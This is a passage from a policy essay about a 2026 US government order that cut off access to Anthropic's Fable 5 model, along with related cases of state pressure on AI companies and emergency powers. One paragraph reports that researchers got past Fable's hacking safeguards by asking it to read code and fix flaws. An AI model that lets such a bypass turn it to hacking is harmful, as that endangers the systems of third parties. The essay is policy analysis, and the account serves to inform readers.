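Five months later the government used export controls on an AI model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, with safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking, and gave a few trusted organisations a less restricted version called Mythos 5. On 12 June, the company received an order to cut off every foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

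The Commerce Department never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal authority for it. The Act lets officials tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that might help somebody develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. An order covering every foreigner, including those in the United States, was unprecedented.

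The trigger was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify software faults. Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which is the sort of defensive work Buterin wants to speed up. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including one from OpenAI, could find the same faults, though the company had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* was more sympathetic to the government, pointing out that Anthropic itself had thought the unrestricted version too dangerous to release. Officials had a reason to worry if people could easily get past the safeguards.

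Officials gave different accounts of what they wanted. Sacks wrote that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, another official told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. A company can do much less to meet the second demand than the first.

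Safety advocates had asked for something like this power, but not for it to be used this way. Transformer called the order the kind of licensing system many of them had long wanted, but "the worst version of one", because it followed no testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic had also supported a power to block unsafe models, under a law with a transparent and fair procedure. In his newsletter, thezvi, Mowshowitz condemned the order and mocked people who said Anthropic had asked for it. He wrote, by comparison, that someone who complains about a cold house may still object when it is burned down. But not everyone who fears AI was upset. In a LessWrong discussion on philipreal's page, one commenter hoped the government would go on to "choke the AI industry to death".

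Opponents of regulation were divided too. Adam Thierer thought Anthropic had helped bring regulation on itself, but he called the order "truly outrageous" and judged it by the same standard he applies to other controls. Ball accused Andreessen of treating Biden's reporting rule as a threat to the whole American industry while cheering this much harsher measure against a company he disliked. Ball also noted that the order was plausibly the first regulation of self-improving AI, though an accidental one, because it barred Anthropic's foreign staff from using the models in their research.

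The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It had also promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, computing power for government research, and its reports on threats before publication. These promises were voluntary, but Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Bove (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors would worry if the government could turn off the company's products whenever it liked.

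### Pressure over private conversations

The Canadian government pressured OpenAI without ordering it to do anything. After a gunman killed eight people in February 2026, the public learned that OpenAI had banned his account months earlier for violent posts. The company's leaders had decided not to tell the police because they saw no sign of a credible and imminent plan. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa to discuss when the company should report users.

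He didn't rely on an AI safety law, and the concern was an ordinary crime, not extinction. People who want to restrict superintelligence hadn't been campaigning for companies to report more of their users, and Plan A's privacy rules would leave some services with nothing to report.

Fable's safeguards, by contrast, led Anthropic to begin keeping users' data for 30 days so that it could detect people who got past them. This is a sensible way to catch hackers, but it also creates records that someone else might want. Patel notes that under current American law, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches doesn't cover data people share with a company. A safety measure can therefore make surveillance easier even when a company adopts it by choice and officials gain no new powers.

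### Whether emergency powers keep growing

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the classic case for fearing emergency powers in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that governments expand in a crisis and shrink afterwards, but not back to where they would otherwise have been, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect. The new offices have staff who want to keep their jobs, some businesses come to depend on the arrangements, and the public gets used to them, so government is already larger when the next crisis begins.

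The Fable order fits this pattern fairly well. The ban ended quickly, but Anthropic had closer ties to the government afterward. Officials also know they can withdraw a model overnight. But some of the cooperation would probably have grown anyway. Anthropic had been letting the government test its models for nearly two years, and ten days before the order, President Trump had asked all AI companies to hand over new models 30 days before release. A few months is also too short to tell whether a power is permanent.

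The older laws are better evidence that powers spread to new purposes. Officials used a law about Korean War factories and another about Chinese components against an American software company. They also extended a method for stopping particular shipments to China so that it covered a chatbot with users worldwide. Each law had a fairly narrow purpose when Congress passed it. Anyone who promises that an AI law will apply only to superintelligence has to explain why officials would treat that law differently.

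But these cases also count against the view that refusing to pass a safety law keeps the state out. The administration that banned Fable had come to office opposed to AI regulation. In February 2025 Vice President Vance warned that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Platformer). The administration could act against Anthropic without changing its mind about legislation, because it already had the powers it used.

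Patel is right that talk of danger can help a government justify itself, even without a law. Sacks defended the Fable order by reminding people that Anthropic itself had described Mythos as a cyberweapon. But keeping quiet about real dangers would be a poor solution, since officials would find out about them anyway, probably in the middle of a crisis.

Ball's strategy of writing narrow rules first looks better after Fable than it did in May. A law could have required the Commerce Department to publish its evidence, compare Fable with rival models and let Anthropic appeal to a judge. None of the four cases happened under such a law, so they can't show that officials would have obeyed it. They also involve only two governments, and two of the four concern the same company.

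To narrow the state's role, Congress would have to make a new, fair procedure the only lawful way to block a model, and restrict the older powers at the same time. If it only added the procedure to existing law, the Commerce Department could still send private letters under the 2018 Act, and the Pentagon could still call a company a supply-chain risk. An official who found the new procedure too slow could ignore it and send another letter.
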